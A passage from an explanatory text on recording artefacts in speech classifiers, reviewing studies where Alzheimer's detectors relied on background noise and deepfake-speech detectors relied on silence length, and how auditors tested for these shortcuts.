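Voice recordings provide the clearest examples of recording artefacts. The models in these studies learned from labelled recordings, but the same tests would also work on an anomaly detector.

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, examined the Pitt corpus, a widely used collection of recordings in which people with and without Alzheimer's disease describe a picture. A model trained on the recordings was right 97.2% of the time, while similar models reached about 80% on other collections. When the researchers cut out all the speech and trained a model on the remaining silences, joined together, it was right 98.9% of the time.

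Another test took a model trained only on participants' speech and used it to predict, from the interviewer's speech alone, whether the participant had Alzheimer's disease. It was correct 83.1% of the time on the Pitt corpus and 64.1% on a Mandarin collection. Interviewers may speak differently to patients, which could explain the Mandarin result. The much higher figure for the Pitt corpus suggests that the model relied on some feature of the recordings themselves.

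When Liu and colleagues removed steady background noise and evened out the volume, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 63.1% on the silences and to 82% on the full recordings, which is close to the results for other collections. A clinic that used the original model could therefore have diagnosed patients by the noise in the room. The same cleaning barely changed the results for the Mandarin recordings, so it probably didn't destroy useful information about speech.

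Systems that detect artificial speech had a similar fault. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) studied ASVspoof 2019, a standard dataset for testing these systems. Its genuine recordings tend to have longer silences at the beginning and end, because speech generators usually produce none. The researchers trained a small network on only the length of the opening silence, and it had an equal error rate of 15.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes accepted equals the share of genuine recordings rejected.

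A more powerful network, trained on the complete recordings, had an equal error rate of 7.4%. When the researchers trimmed the silences from the test recordings only, the rate rose to 35.3%. A fraudster could exploit this weakness by adding a second of silence to a fake. Silence can still be a valid clue because it contains faint room and microphone noise that a generator may fail to imitate, so Müller and colleagues object to the unequal lengths of the silences, not to the use of silence.

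Newer speech networks still have this problem. Elabid and Arar (2026), in *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?*, trained a small classifier on each of the 12 layers of WavLM, a network pretrained on large amounts of speech. Trimming silence from only the test recordings raised the equal error rate by 6.3 to 19.9 percentage points, depending on the layer. For three layers, training on trimmed recordings reduced errors on a separate collection of real and fake recordings of public figures, even when those recordings kept their silences.

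An auditor can also add silence instead of removing it. In *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*, Rubio, Bello and colleagues (2026) put four seconds of silence or noise before or after the speech. They reason that this can't erase the traces that a speech generator leaves in the voice, so a system that gets worse must have relied on the silences. Doing this to fakes alone increased one system's error score by 44 to 66 times its original value, which was very low. In another system, which made more errors to begin with, the score rose by at most 1.4 times its original value. Filtering out parts of the sound is less conclusive, because it can also remove real evidence of a fake.

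The organisers of ASVspoof 5, a later collection, trimmed the silences from the evaluation recordings but left them in the training data. Rubio and colleagues found that adding this training data to the 2019 recordings made silence an even stronger clue to which recordings were fake. Adding training data doesn't remove a recording artefact if the new recordings have it too.
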